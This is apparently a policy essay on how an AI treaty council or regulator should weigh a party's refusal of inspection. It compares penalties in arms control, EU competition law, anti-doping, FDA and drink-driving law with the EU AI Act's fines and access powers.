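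The council should pay close attention to whether a party that refuses entry also refuses to preserve its logs. Keeping the logs under seal exposes no secrets, and an innocent party has good reason to do it, since the logs are its best defence. A party that refuses entry but seals its logs looks much less suspicious than one that also refuses to preserve them.

Missing records are harder to interpret. Some AI companies offer a service that stores none of the customer's data, so an honest operator may have nothing to hand over. Cost is a poor excuse for not keeping records, because Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data customers send to a large model would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. If the treaty specified in advance which records operators must keep, a missing record would be stronger evidence of a violation.

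The same chips can do both lawful and banned work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes computing power as much more dual-use than the materials for nuclear weapons. A busy data centre is therefore not very suspicious to begin with, which keeps the starting figure in the calculation low.

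Some innocent operators may not be able to prove their innocence even if they want to. AI chips can also run programs unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulations, and a method for checking AI training may not work for them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could move such work to other kinds of chips, the two sides could examine the code together, or inspectors could look at the work openly if it isn't sensitive. Until the parties agree on one of these methods, the council should record that it cannot verify what the chips did, without treating the operator as having refused inspection.

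### Can inspectors check without seeing the secrets?

Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and check the power supply without new technology, but they might not learn whether anyone had carried out a banned run. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) thought that detecting such a run on site would probably require chips that log their activity. Without those logs, an operator's decision to accept or refuse a visit is weaker evidence of whether it carried out a banned run.

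Confidential computing could let inspectors look deeper. This hardware feature lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's inputs. Inspectors could test a model without copying it or showing the developer their test questions, and both sides could limit the output to a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that confidential computing did not yet support work spread across several AI chips, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands.

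Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of all data passing in or out. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors could pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

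This design would make a refusal much easier to interpret. The operator could no longer say that a record never existed, because the inspectors would already hold its hash. It also couldn't easily plead trade secrecy, since the inspectors would never see the contents. An operator that still refused would have few innocent explanations other than having lost the data or distrusting the facility. But the device exists only as a specification. The designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they leave the checking facility to other researchers.

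Other researchers are trying to identify a chip's work from the electricity it draws, which needs no access to the model or the customers' data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) cites recordings of Nvidia's H200 chips training models, answering queries and doing work unrelated to AI. The council would need to compare these kinds of work to test state A's claim that the chips were only serving customers.

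Methods that rely on people are simpler. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews close to ready, although both depend on how loyal employees are to their employer. Inspectors could agree the questions with the company beforehand and keep technical details out of them. A company that still refused to let any engineer speak to inspectors in private would struggle to argue that it was protecting trade secrets.

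Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical difficulty they identified, but they say that many of the technologies still need to be built and tested. Until then, a large share of innocent operators could well keep refusing. This weakens the paper's suggestion that others could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, "as in nuclear non-proliferation", because that presumption would be reasonable only if few innocent operators refused. The nuclear comparison is also too strong, because the IAEA's Board could act against North Korea and Iran without presuming diversion.

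### Training size, capabilities and uses

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the treaty bans, because some bans are easier to check without exposing secrets.

| What the treaty bans | What inspectors must find out | Main innocent reasons to refuse | Weight of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a set size | How much computing went into training | Trade secrets, if the check exposes more than the total | Potentially high |
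| Models with dangerous capabilities | How a model performs on tests | Theft of the model, distrust of the tests | Moderate |
| Certain uses of a model | What users did with it | Customers' privacy, military secrets | Usually low |

Inspectors can check a limit on training size without understanding the model. Baker and colleagues note that enforcing a ban on certain kinds of development doesn't require a detailed check of other work on the chips, as long as inspectors can verify the total computing used for development. A cap on chip ownership is even easier to check, because inspectors only have to find and count the chips. An operator that refuses even a count is very unlikely to be doing so to protect its algorithms.

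Arms control has worked well with narrow questions like these. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. The inspectors had to check that no truck carried the banned missile, and the Soviet Union could allow this without explaining everything else the factory did.

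A refusal is harder to interpret when the inspection would test a model's capabilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms control relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats checking the authenticity of model evaluations as a separate task from checking for large training runs. Even when a result is authentic, people can disagree about whether the model is dangerous. A developer might refuse the tests because it fears theft or expects hostile inspectors to exaggerate the results. It might also refuse because it doesn't know whether its model would pass, which would show that it is worried but not that it knows of a breach.

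Bans on particular uses of AI are the hardest to check without intruding on people who have done nothing wrong. To learn whether someone used a model to plan cyberattacks, inspectors may need to examine what users asked it, and most of those users will be innocent. The harmful activity may also be too small to detect by the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, which are for work on thousands of chips over several months. A refusal to open all the customer logs would therefore reveal little, but it would be considerably more suspicious to withhold the records of one account after a victim had traced an attack to it.

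A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation if the treaty requires an activity than if it bans one. Suppose developers have to run a safety test before releasing a model. A developer that ran the test can show the results without opening the rest of its business to inspectors. It may still want to hide an embarrassing score, but it has little reason to withhold proof that the test took place.

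## How heavy must the penalty for refusing be?

If refusing inspectors harms a violator less than letting them in, the violator has reason to accept the penalty for refusing and keep the violation secret. But a penalty heavy enough to change that will also fall on innocent parties that refuse for other reasons.

### The violator's choice

Suppose the company in state A has carried out a banned training run. Let S be the sanction for the run and R the sanction for refusing inspectors. If the company admits the inspectors, they expose the run with probability d. If it refuses, the council may still find against it on the training charge, with probability q, based on the refusal and whatever other evidence the council has.

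Letting the inspectors in costs the company d × S on average. Refusing costs it R for certain, plus q × S on average. So:

refusing pays if R < (d − q) × S

If S is 100, d is 80% and q is 20%, then admitting the inspectors costs 80 and refusing costs R + 20. R must be at least 60 to remove the advantage of refusing. Other values of d and q give quite different answers:

| Chance that inspection exposes the breach (d) | Chance of an adverse finding after a refusal (q) | Smallest sufficient R, if S = 100 |
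|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 80 |
| 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 30% | 20% | 10 |

A council willing to draw adverse inferences can therefore rely on a lighter penalty for refusing. The penalty must be heavier when inspectors are better, because a violator has more to fear from letting them in.

The formula assumes that the violator knows these numbers, cares only about average losses, and always incurs the penalty R. The last assumption is doubtful, given how unevenly the IAEA's Board has treated uncooperative states. If the council imposed the penalty in only half the cases, R would have to be 120, more than the sanction for the banned run itself.

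It also assumes that a company caught after refusing receives both sanctions. If the council deducted R from S in such cases, R would have to be 75. S also has to include everything the violator loses by being caught. If a violator who is caught must also give up a very valuable model, the official sanction is smaller than S, and a penalty for refusing based on that sanction will be too low.

### A tenth of the main penalty

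EU competition law sets a far lower penalty for refusing an inspection than for the underlying breach. The European Commission can inspect a company's offices without warning to look for evidence of a cartel. Under Regulation 1/2003, it can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking the competition rules, but only up to 1% for obstructing an inspection. If both fines were at their maximum, a company would expect to lose less money by refusing whenever an inspection raised the chance of the larger fine by more than ten percentage points.

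In May 2006, European Commission inspectors left documents in a room at the German energy company E.ON Energie and sealed the door overnight. The next morning the seal showed signs of having been removed. E.ON suggested other causes, including vibrations and cleaning fluid, but the EU's courts upheld a fine of €38 million. Under the Court of Justice's judgment in *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), the Commission can fine a company for breaking a seal deliberately or through negligence. The Commission didn't have to show that anyone had entered the room or touched the papers. It later settled its investigation of E.ON's conduct in the electricity market without finding that the company had broken competition law.

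E.ON Energie's fine for breaking a seal was about 0.14% of its turnover, according to EUbusiness. The lower EU court reasoned that a fine should be high enough that no company could gain by breaking a seal. That is the right test, but this fine may not have met it, because the maximum fine for the suspected offence was about seventy times as high.

International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), which makes ingredients for perfumes and food, paid even less in absolute terms. During an inspection in March 2023, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The European Commission fined IFF €15.9 million (*Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages*, 2024). The Law Society of Ireland's *Fine a warning on ‘dawn raid’ data deletions* (2024) notes that the employee already knew about the inspection, and that the Commission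 had halved the fine because IFF cooperated after the deletion came to light.

The remaining fine was roughly 0.15% of IFF's turnover. If the messages would have raised the chance of a maximum cartel fine by even two percentage points, deleting them would have saved the company money on average. Most cartel fines are well below the maximum, so this somewhat exaggerates the temptation to delete, but the penalty was clearly not ruinous.

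The Commission imposed more than €42 billion in fines under Regulation 1/2003 between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). E.ON, IFF, the French utility Suez Environnement and the Czech energy group EPH together paid about €64 million for obstructing inspections in that period, or 0.15% of the total. The small share could mean that companies rarely obstruct inspections or that the Commission rarely catches them.

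Companies have other reasons to admit inspectors. National police can help the Commission's inspectors get in, so a refusal may gain a company only a few hours. The Commission can also increase the cartel fine for obstruction instead of punishing the obstruction separately. In 2007 it raised Sony's fine in a videotape cartel by 30% because one employee had refused to answer questions and another had shredded documents. International inspectors at a data centre in state A would have no police to call, so an AI treaty that copied the 1% cap would copy only the weakest part of the EU's system.

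The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which deals with companies that receive distorting subsidies from non-EU governments, discourages refusals in a different way. Its fines have the same 1% and 10% caps, but if a company withholds information needed to decide whether a government payment benefited it, the Commission may treat the payment as having done so. This raises q in the formula without changing R.

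The Commission opened its first formal obstruction case under this regulation on 31 July 2026, against the companies behind the shopping platform Temu, as Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement* (2026) reports. The charges are preliminary, and according to In Principle's *The FSR in practice*, they so far concern only Temu's alleged failure to hand over information and documents, not the suspected subsidies.

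Regulation 1/2003 is under review. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025) lists the topics of a public consultation, which included compulsory interviews and orders to preserve evidence. The level of fines was not among them, though some respondents raised it anyway. The Commission planned to propose a new law in the third quarter of 2026 and expected the Council to adopt it in 2027 or 2028. On that timetable, the 1% cap will remain in force beyond 2026 whatever the proposal contains. Preservation orders could help with cases like IFF's, but only if the penalty for breaking one is worse than the consequences of obeying it.

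The United Kingdom has raised its penalties for obstruction to the EU's level. In January 2025 it increased the maximum for failing to comply with a competition investigation from £30,000 to 1% of turnover, according to A&O Shearman's *Spotlight on procedural compliance*. The old maximum was too small to matter much to a large company.

The Commission has also begun to punish less dramatic failures. In 2025 it fined Eurofield, a French maker of sports surfaces, for an incomplete reply to a request for information. EU Reporter describes this as the first such fine in an EU antitrust investigation. According to Bird & Bird's *Avoiding risks when responding to competition authority information requests*, the Commission set the fine at 0.3% of turnover, then cut it by 30% for cooperation, to €172,000.

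### The same penalty as doping

Sport treats refusing a test about as severely as failing one. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the code that most international sports follow. Its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) makes it a violation to evade a test, or to refuse or fail to give a sample "without compelling justification" after proper notice. The authorities don't have to show that the athlete took anything.

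The Code also treats refusals as evidence, but at the hearing. If an athlete accused of doping won't attend and answer questions, the panel may draw an adverse inference. Simply failing to help investigators is not tampering under the Code, although a sport's own rules may punish it.

Under the 2021 Code, which applies until the end of 2026, the standard ban for refusing a test is four years. An athlete who merely failed to give a sample can reduce the ban to two years by proving that the failure was not intentional, and exceptional circumstances can reduce the ban in other cases. A positive test for a substance such as an anabolic steroid also brings four years unless the athlete proves that the use was not intentional, according to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*. For substances that athletes more often take by accident, the usual ban is two years unless the authorities prove intent.

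The 2027 Code keeps the wording of the refusal rule, as WADA's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* shows, but the sanctions for positive tests have changed more. Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* describes a new tiered scheme in which intentional doping still brings a four-year ban. Athletes who show how the substance got into their body and that they did not intend to dope can still get two years or less. The Code also offers a 25% reduction for admitting a violation and accepting the sanction within 20 days of the charge. This could reduce a four-year ban to three years for either a refuser or a steroid user.

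An equal penalty is always enough in the simple formula, because d − q can't be more than one. It may be more than enough, since many doping tests come too late to find anything and d is probably well below 80%. Athletes who took something by accident also have good reason to give a sample, because they can then try to explain the result and get a shorter ban.

Viktor Troicki, a Serbian tennis player, was banned for not giving a blood sample, even though he probably had nothing to hide. At a tournament in Monte Carlo in 2013, he gave a urine sample but not a blood sample, saying that he felt ill and believed the doping control officer had excused him. His blood test the next day was clean, which doesn't prove that the missed sample would have been. The Court of Arbitration for Sport said that nobody was suggesting he had tried to hide a banned substance, but it only reduced his ban from 18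 months to 12.

The Chinese swimmer Sun Yang had a less sympathetic case. In 2018 he disputed his testers' credentials, and a guard used a hammer to break the container holding his blood sample. The same court eventually banned him for four years and three months. In its first ruling, which a Swiss court set aside over an arbitrator's apparent bias, the court had pointed out that he could have left the sample with the testers and challenged their credentials later. An AI company that doubts the inspectors' authority could similarly let them seal its logs while it disputes their right to read them.

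Punishing refusal as heavily as the violation itself is easier to defend in sport than it would be for AI. A urine test takes little time and reveals few secrets that a rival could use. An AI inspection might expose a model's weights, so a treaty that adopted the four-year rule would also need to limit inspectors to similarly narrow tests.

### When a refusal makes a drug "adulterated"

American drug law goes further and treats a refusal as if it were the underlying breach. Since 2012, 21 U.S.C. 351(j) has counted a drug as adulterated, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it, when the owner or operator of the plant that made or stored it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection".

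Refusing an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already illegal in itself. Under the 2012 rule, drugs from a factory that refuses also count as adulterated, so selling them in the United States is illegal and the FDA can have them seized or stop them at the border. This matters most for factories abroad, because an American court can authorise the FDA to enter a plant in Ohio but not one in India. In 2016, the FDA told a Japanese ingredient maker that its drugs were adulterated after staff had stood shoulder to shoulder to keep an investigator out of part of the laboratory.

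In the formula, q is now 100%, so a violator gains nothing by refusing, even if R is zero. But a company that sells little in the United States has much less to lose and might well prefer to give up the market.

Deeming a drug "adulterated" because its maker refused inspection is less unfair than it sounds. American law already applied the word to drugs from factories with poor manufacturing practices, even if the pills themselves were good. Calling a drug adulterated therefore means something like "nobody can vouch for how this was made", which is true if the maker has kept inspectors out. A declaration that state A trained a forbidden model can only mean that it did, so an AI law could follow the American example more honestly by deeming the company's models unfit for sale until inspectors have seen the data centre.

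Under its guidance, the FDA also accepts reasonable explanations for delaying an inspection or limiting access, such as keeping an investigator out of a sterile area until the investigator has put on the right clothing. A foreign company can ask to have its products readmitted once it has let the inspectors in.

### Drivers who refuse a breath test

The best evidence on how people respond to such penalties comes from American drivers. State "implied consent" laws treat anyone who drives on a public road as having agreed to an alcohol test if the police arrest them for drunk driving. Drivers who refuse usually lose their licence for a time, and some states also make refusal a crime.

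Refusal rates vary widely by state. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Congress in 2008 that the rates for 2005 ranged from 2.4% in Delaware to 81% in New Hampshire and averaged about 22%. The average was about the same in its figures for 2011.

Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup (2005), in *Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement*, found that refusal rates appeared to be lower in states where refusing had worse consequences than failing the test, as the formula would predict. Criminal penalties also seem to go with lower refusal rates. In 2011, when refusal was a crime in Minnesota but not yet in North Dakota, 12% of drivers refused in Minnesota and 21% in North Dakota.

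A comparison of two states can't show that the criminal penalty caused the difference, though. Police in one state may explain the consequences more clearly, or defence lawyers in the other may advise everyone to refuse. States also count refusals differently, and some don't report them at all. A state may even make refusal a crime because so many drivers refuse, which would make the penalty look useless or harmful. A better study would follow one state before and after a change in the law and compare it with similar states. Florida, which has had one of the highest refusal rates in the country, made a first refusal a crime in October 2025, so researchers can now do such a study there.

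Some police forces avoid the problem by getting a warrant for a blood test. *Use of Warrants for Breath Test Refusal* (Hedlund and Beirness, 2007) studied this practice in Arizona, Michigan, Oregon and Utah, and concluded that warrants reduced refusals and led to more guilty pleas and fewer trials. Its case studies relied heavily on interviews with police, prosecutors and judges, who may have favoured their own methods. But the result is plausible, because refusing is pointless if the police get the evidence anyway. The blood tests could also show how many refusers were sober, which can't be determined from refusal rates alone.

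The US Supreme Court has allowed a refusal to be treated as both a breach and evidence, within limits. In South Dakota v. Neville (1983), a driver had declined a blood-alcohol test, saying "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test." The Court held that prosecutors could tell the jury about his refusal without violating his right not to incriminate himself. It reasoned that because the state could lawfully have made him take the test, it did him no wrong by letting him refuse and attaching consequences to the refusal. South Dakota could also suspend his licence for refusing.

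In Birchfield v. North Dakota (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a state could make it a crime to refuse a breath test, but not to refuse a blood test when police have no warrant. A breath test is quick and reveals only the alcohol level, whereas a blood test requires a needle and leaves police with a sample they could analyse for other information. The Court also noted that if the penalty for driving very drunk, or for a repeat offence, is higher than the penalty for refusing, the worst offenders have a reason to refuse.

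Canada sets the minimum fine for a driver's first refusal to take an alcohol test at 2,000 Canadian dollars, the same as for drivers in the highest alcohol band and twice the ordinary minimum.

Drivers are an imperfect guide to how governments and AI companies would respond to penalties. Drivers decide in minutes, often while drunk, and many don't know what the penalties are. A company would have lawyers to weigh the penalties, so it might respond to them more reliably. The distinction in Birchfield applies better to AI inspections. There is a good case for a treaty that punishes a company for refusing to let inspectors count its chips, but a much weaker case for punishing it equally for refusing to let them copy its model.

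### The cost to innocent refusers

A strong argument against heavy penalties is that many of the operators penalised may have done nothing else wrong. In the invented example of 1,000 suspicious data centres, 270 innocent operators and 90 violators refused inspection. With a penalty of 60 each, innocent operators would bear three-quarters of the total punishment. Protected access cut the number of innocent refusers to 27, which would reduce their share to less than a quarter.

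Operators who refuse inspection have all broken the duty to cooperate, and a heavy penalty would persuade some of them to let inspectors in. But an operator who refuses in order to protect a hospital's records surely doesn't deserve 60% of the sanction for a secret training run. If the council agreed, it might quietly excuse such operators, and violators would soon learn to give the same excuse.

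A penalty that grows with time can better separate innocent operators from violators. Suppose the council charges 1 unit on the first day of a refusal, 2 on the second and so on. An innocent operator that needs three days to cover its secrets and arrange a visit pays 6. A violator that keeps refusing has paid 66 by the eleventh day, above the threshold of 60.

EU competition law also lets the Commission impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company submit to an inspection. At that rate, the penalties would take 73 days to reach 1% of the company's annual turnover and two years to reach 10%. Daily penalties can still become very large. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 for abusing its dominant position, and later imposed more than €1.1 billion in daily penalties because Microsoft had not properly complied with the decision, though a court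 reduced the total slightly.

A daily penalty works poorly if a violator needs only a few days to destroy the evidence. It could delete its logs on the first night, admit the inspectors on the third day and pay the same 6 units as the innocent operator. The penalty for refusing entry can start low only if the operator lets inspectors seal the logs at once, for example through a copy held by someone both sides trust. Destroying the logs or breaking the seal should bring a fixed penalty close to S from the start, which is far more than E.ON or IFF paid.

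The council could also give the operator time to correct its refusal before imposing any penalty, say 48 hours to admit the inspectors or offer another way to answer their question. An innocent operator would usually accept. Troicki could not correct his refusal because the evidence in his blood might have changed overnight, but sealed logs will be the same after two days.

State A may refuse to pay a fine. A halt to chip deliveries would hurt A more the longer it refuses inspectors, but it would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips.

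## What do AI laws do when a developer refuses access?

The EU's AI Act sets the same maximum fine for refusing access to a general-purpose AI model as for breaking the rules on such models. For the AI practices that the Act bans outright, the maximum fine for refusing access is lower than the one for the practice itself. The AI laws of California, New York and South Korea give regulators much weaker rights of access. None of the four laws has a rule that lets a regulator presume from a refusal that the developer committed the underlying breach.

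### One maximum fine for models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act doesn't forbid anyone to train one, but it requires providers, the companies that put these models on the EU market, to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the risks of large-scale harm. The underlying breach is therefore usually a failure to do something the Act requires.

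The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The fines are in the European Commission's *Article 101*, which sets a cap of 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose one if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules
- ignores a request for documents or information under Article 91, or gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer
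- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested, such as withdrawing a model
- denies the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

Refusing access is a separate breach under the EU AI Act, and the Commission doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusals, but Article 101 has no such tier. Those figures match a rule in Article 99, which covers AI systems (the products people use), not the models inside them.

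In EU competition law, the maximum fine for obstruction is a tenth of the maximum for the main violations. The AI Act sets the same maximum for both, but the actual fines may still differ. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of each infringement, and could well decide that a late reply deserves a small fraction of the 3% maximum.

The European Commission's *Article 91* says that a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, what the Commission wants and by when. The request must also warn the provider about the fines for a misleading answer, but it need not mention the fines for giving no answer. A lack of warning would still be a weak defence for a provider that didn't answer, because Article 101 expressly mentions unanswered requests.

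### What the Commission can ask to see

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying, if the documents don't make that clear. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted two weeks before its powers began. The Commission can ask to use the model through an API, the ordinary connection that software uses. It can also ask for:

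- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The provider must not impose technical limits that would materially hinder the evaluation. It may also have to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the provider from learning the tests, but an innocent company could reasonably worry about losing a record that might show whether an evaluator had copied something.

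National authorities face a stricter rule when they want the source code of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. They must first exhaust the checks they can make with the documents and data, or show that these checks are insufficient. The implementing regulation sets no similar condition for access to a model's weights. It only requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", although the Act separately bars authorities from requesting more data than is strictly necessary.

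The Commission has no express power under Articles 91 to 93 to enter a model provider's offices. A refusal would look more like an unanswered letter or missing login details than like state A's locked gate.

### The provider's safeguards

Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements and consider any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to the expert, but has no veto, and can ask for more time. The Commission may agree to an extension if it won't harm the investigation.

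Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

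Most of these safeguards protect a provider against an unfair fine but do less for one that fears losing its model. The regulation has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access. The AI Office may discuss a provider's internal testing and safeguards with it before asking for access, though it doesn't have to, and the two sides could use that discussion to agree on similar rules.

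The provider also has to justify its claims of secrecy when the Commission asks. If the provider doesn't identify its business secrets or explain why they are secret, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This small presumption against an uncooperative company affects who may see a document, but has no bearing on whether the company broke the Act.

### Keeping a model off the market

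The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation.

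On a plain reading, a refusal could supply that finding of infringement. The Act says that a provider "shall" give the access requested, so refusing is itself an infringement and is easy to show. The Commission would still have to show the urgent risk, which would take other evidence, such as a recent incident or the results of outside tests. With that evidence, it could keep the model off the market without deciding whether the provider had broken the rules on systemic risk.

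Article 93 offers a slower way to do the same thing. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a provider could block that request by preventing the evaluation. But the Commission can ask for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall without meeting that condition, as long as it considers the request necessary and appropriate. The wording could therefore allow a recall based only on a refusal, though a court might not accept it.

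### Banned practices and the 2026 amendments

Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

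The new ban covers systems built to produce such material, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it if their provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An authority therefore has to find out what safeguards exist. A refusal would be fairly strong evidence that these are lacking, because a provider with good filters could usually show them without revealing much else.

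Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current penalties. The maximum fine for a banned practice is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority wrong, incomplete or misleading information is 1% or €7.5 million.

Neither clause mentions a company that gives no information at all. Article 99 leaves this gap to the member states, which must set penalties for any infringement of the Act. A separate EU regulation on product checks requires member states to let their authorities demand documents and enter premises, but it also leaves the penalties to national law. The penalty for an outright refusal can therefore differ between countries. Providers of high-risk systems will have to demonstrate compliance on request, with fines for failing to do so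 capped at 3%. However, most of the rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027.

The 2026 amendments partly filled this gap. They put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If one of these companies defies an AI Office decision ordering it to hand over information or admit inspectors, the fine is now capped at 3% or €15 million. The amendments did not change Article 101 or the 7% and 1% caps.

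For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fines are:

| Conduct | Cap | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 7% | €3.5 billion |
| Defying an AI Office decision about an AI system | 3% | €1.5 billion |
| Misleading information about an AI system | 1% | €0.5 billion |
| Breach, refusal or misleading answer about a general-purpose model | 3% | €1.5 billion |

For AI systems, the maximum fine for a misleading answer is a third of the maximum for a refusal. A company with something to hide could therefore send the AI Office a few harmless documents in reply. The Commission could argue that such an incomplete reply fails to comply with its decision and so falls under the 3% cap for refusals, but the Act doesn't define the boundary between the two offences.

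The AI Office can also issue a "simple request" about an AI system. The company is free to ignore it, and the Office can fine the company only if it answers with wrong or misleading information.

### When refusing could pay

Suppose the €50 billion company runs a banned practice and every fine is set at its maximum. Refusing the AI Office access then saves the company money on average if granting it would raise the chance of the €3.5 billion fine by more than about 43 percentage points. Giving a misleading answer saves money on average if a truthful one would raise that chance by more than about 14 points.

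With the figures used earlier for state A, inspectors would expose the practice 80% of the time, and the authority would prove it 20% of the time without them. On average, admitting inspectors costs the company €2.8 billion, while refusing them costs €2.2 billion. A misleading answer costs only €1.2 billion, even if the authority always discovers the deception.

The amendments added daily penalties that could change this result. *Article 75c*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, now lets the AI Office use them to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, or answer a request the Office has made by decision. The cap is 5% a day, presumably of average daily turnover, although the clause is clumsily worded. At the cap, this company would pay about €6.8 million a day, so after 88 days refusing would no longer be cheaper than admitting the inspectors.

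A company could destroy its records long before then. The AI Office can order it to keep them, and the 3% cap applies to fines for breaking that order. The threat of such a fine is a far stronger deterrent than the fine IFF paid for its deleted messages. But a company might still accept a €1.5 billion fine to get rid of evidence that would lead to a €3.5 billion one.

For general-purpose models the fines are equal, so a company considering only maximum fines would never gain by refusing. But it could also have to withdraw the model. If a withdrawal would bring its total loss to €5 billion, the same 60-point difference is worth €3 billion, twice the maximum fine for refusing. The Commission can remove most of the advantage of refusing by making clear that it will seek to withdraw a model it isn't allowed to evaluate.

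Daily penalties may not be available against model providers. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention a "periodic penalty payment" in passing, but neither sets a rate or clearly gives the Commission power to impose one. The Commission may instead have to send a new request and fine the provider again.

### Can the Commission infer the breach?

The Act expressly makes refusing access a separate breach, but it doesn't expressly adopt any of the other four designs for treating a refusal. Nothing in its enforcement chapters lets an authority presume from a refusal that the company broke other rules.

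The omission looks deliberate, or at least informed. EU lawmakers had written such a rule into the Foreign Subsidies Regulation in 2022, two years before they passed the AI Act, and they had another chance to add one to the AI Act in 2026.

The Act doesn't forbid an ordinary adverse inference either. EU courts generally let the Commission rely on any relevant evidence, so it could probably count a refusal alongside leaked documents, outside tests or an employee's testimony. It would still have to prove the infringement, and a court would be unlikely to uphold a fine for poor risk management that rested on the refusal alone. When national authorities decide the size of a fine under Article 99 for a breach they have already proved, they also consider how far the company cooperated in remedying it.

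Two other rules deal with missing information without inferring anything from it. Under the first, a national authority that can't finish checking a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Under the second, if a high-risk system's technical documentation is not available, the authority tells the provider to correct this and, if the problem persists, takes steps to restrict, ban or recall the system. The authority doesn't have to show that the system is unsafe, much as the FDA can keep out drugs from a factory that has refused inspection.

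### The first requests

The European Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office still prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if those aren't enough. Limited staff may be one reason, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people.

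The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some leading developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some of these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

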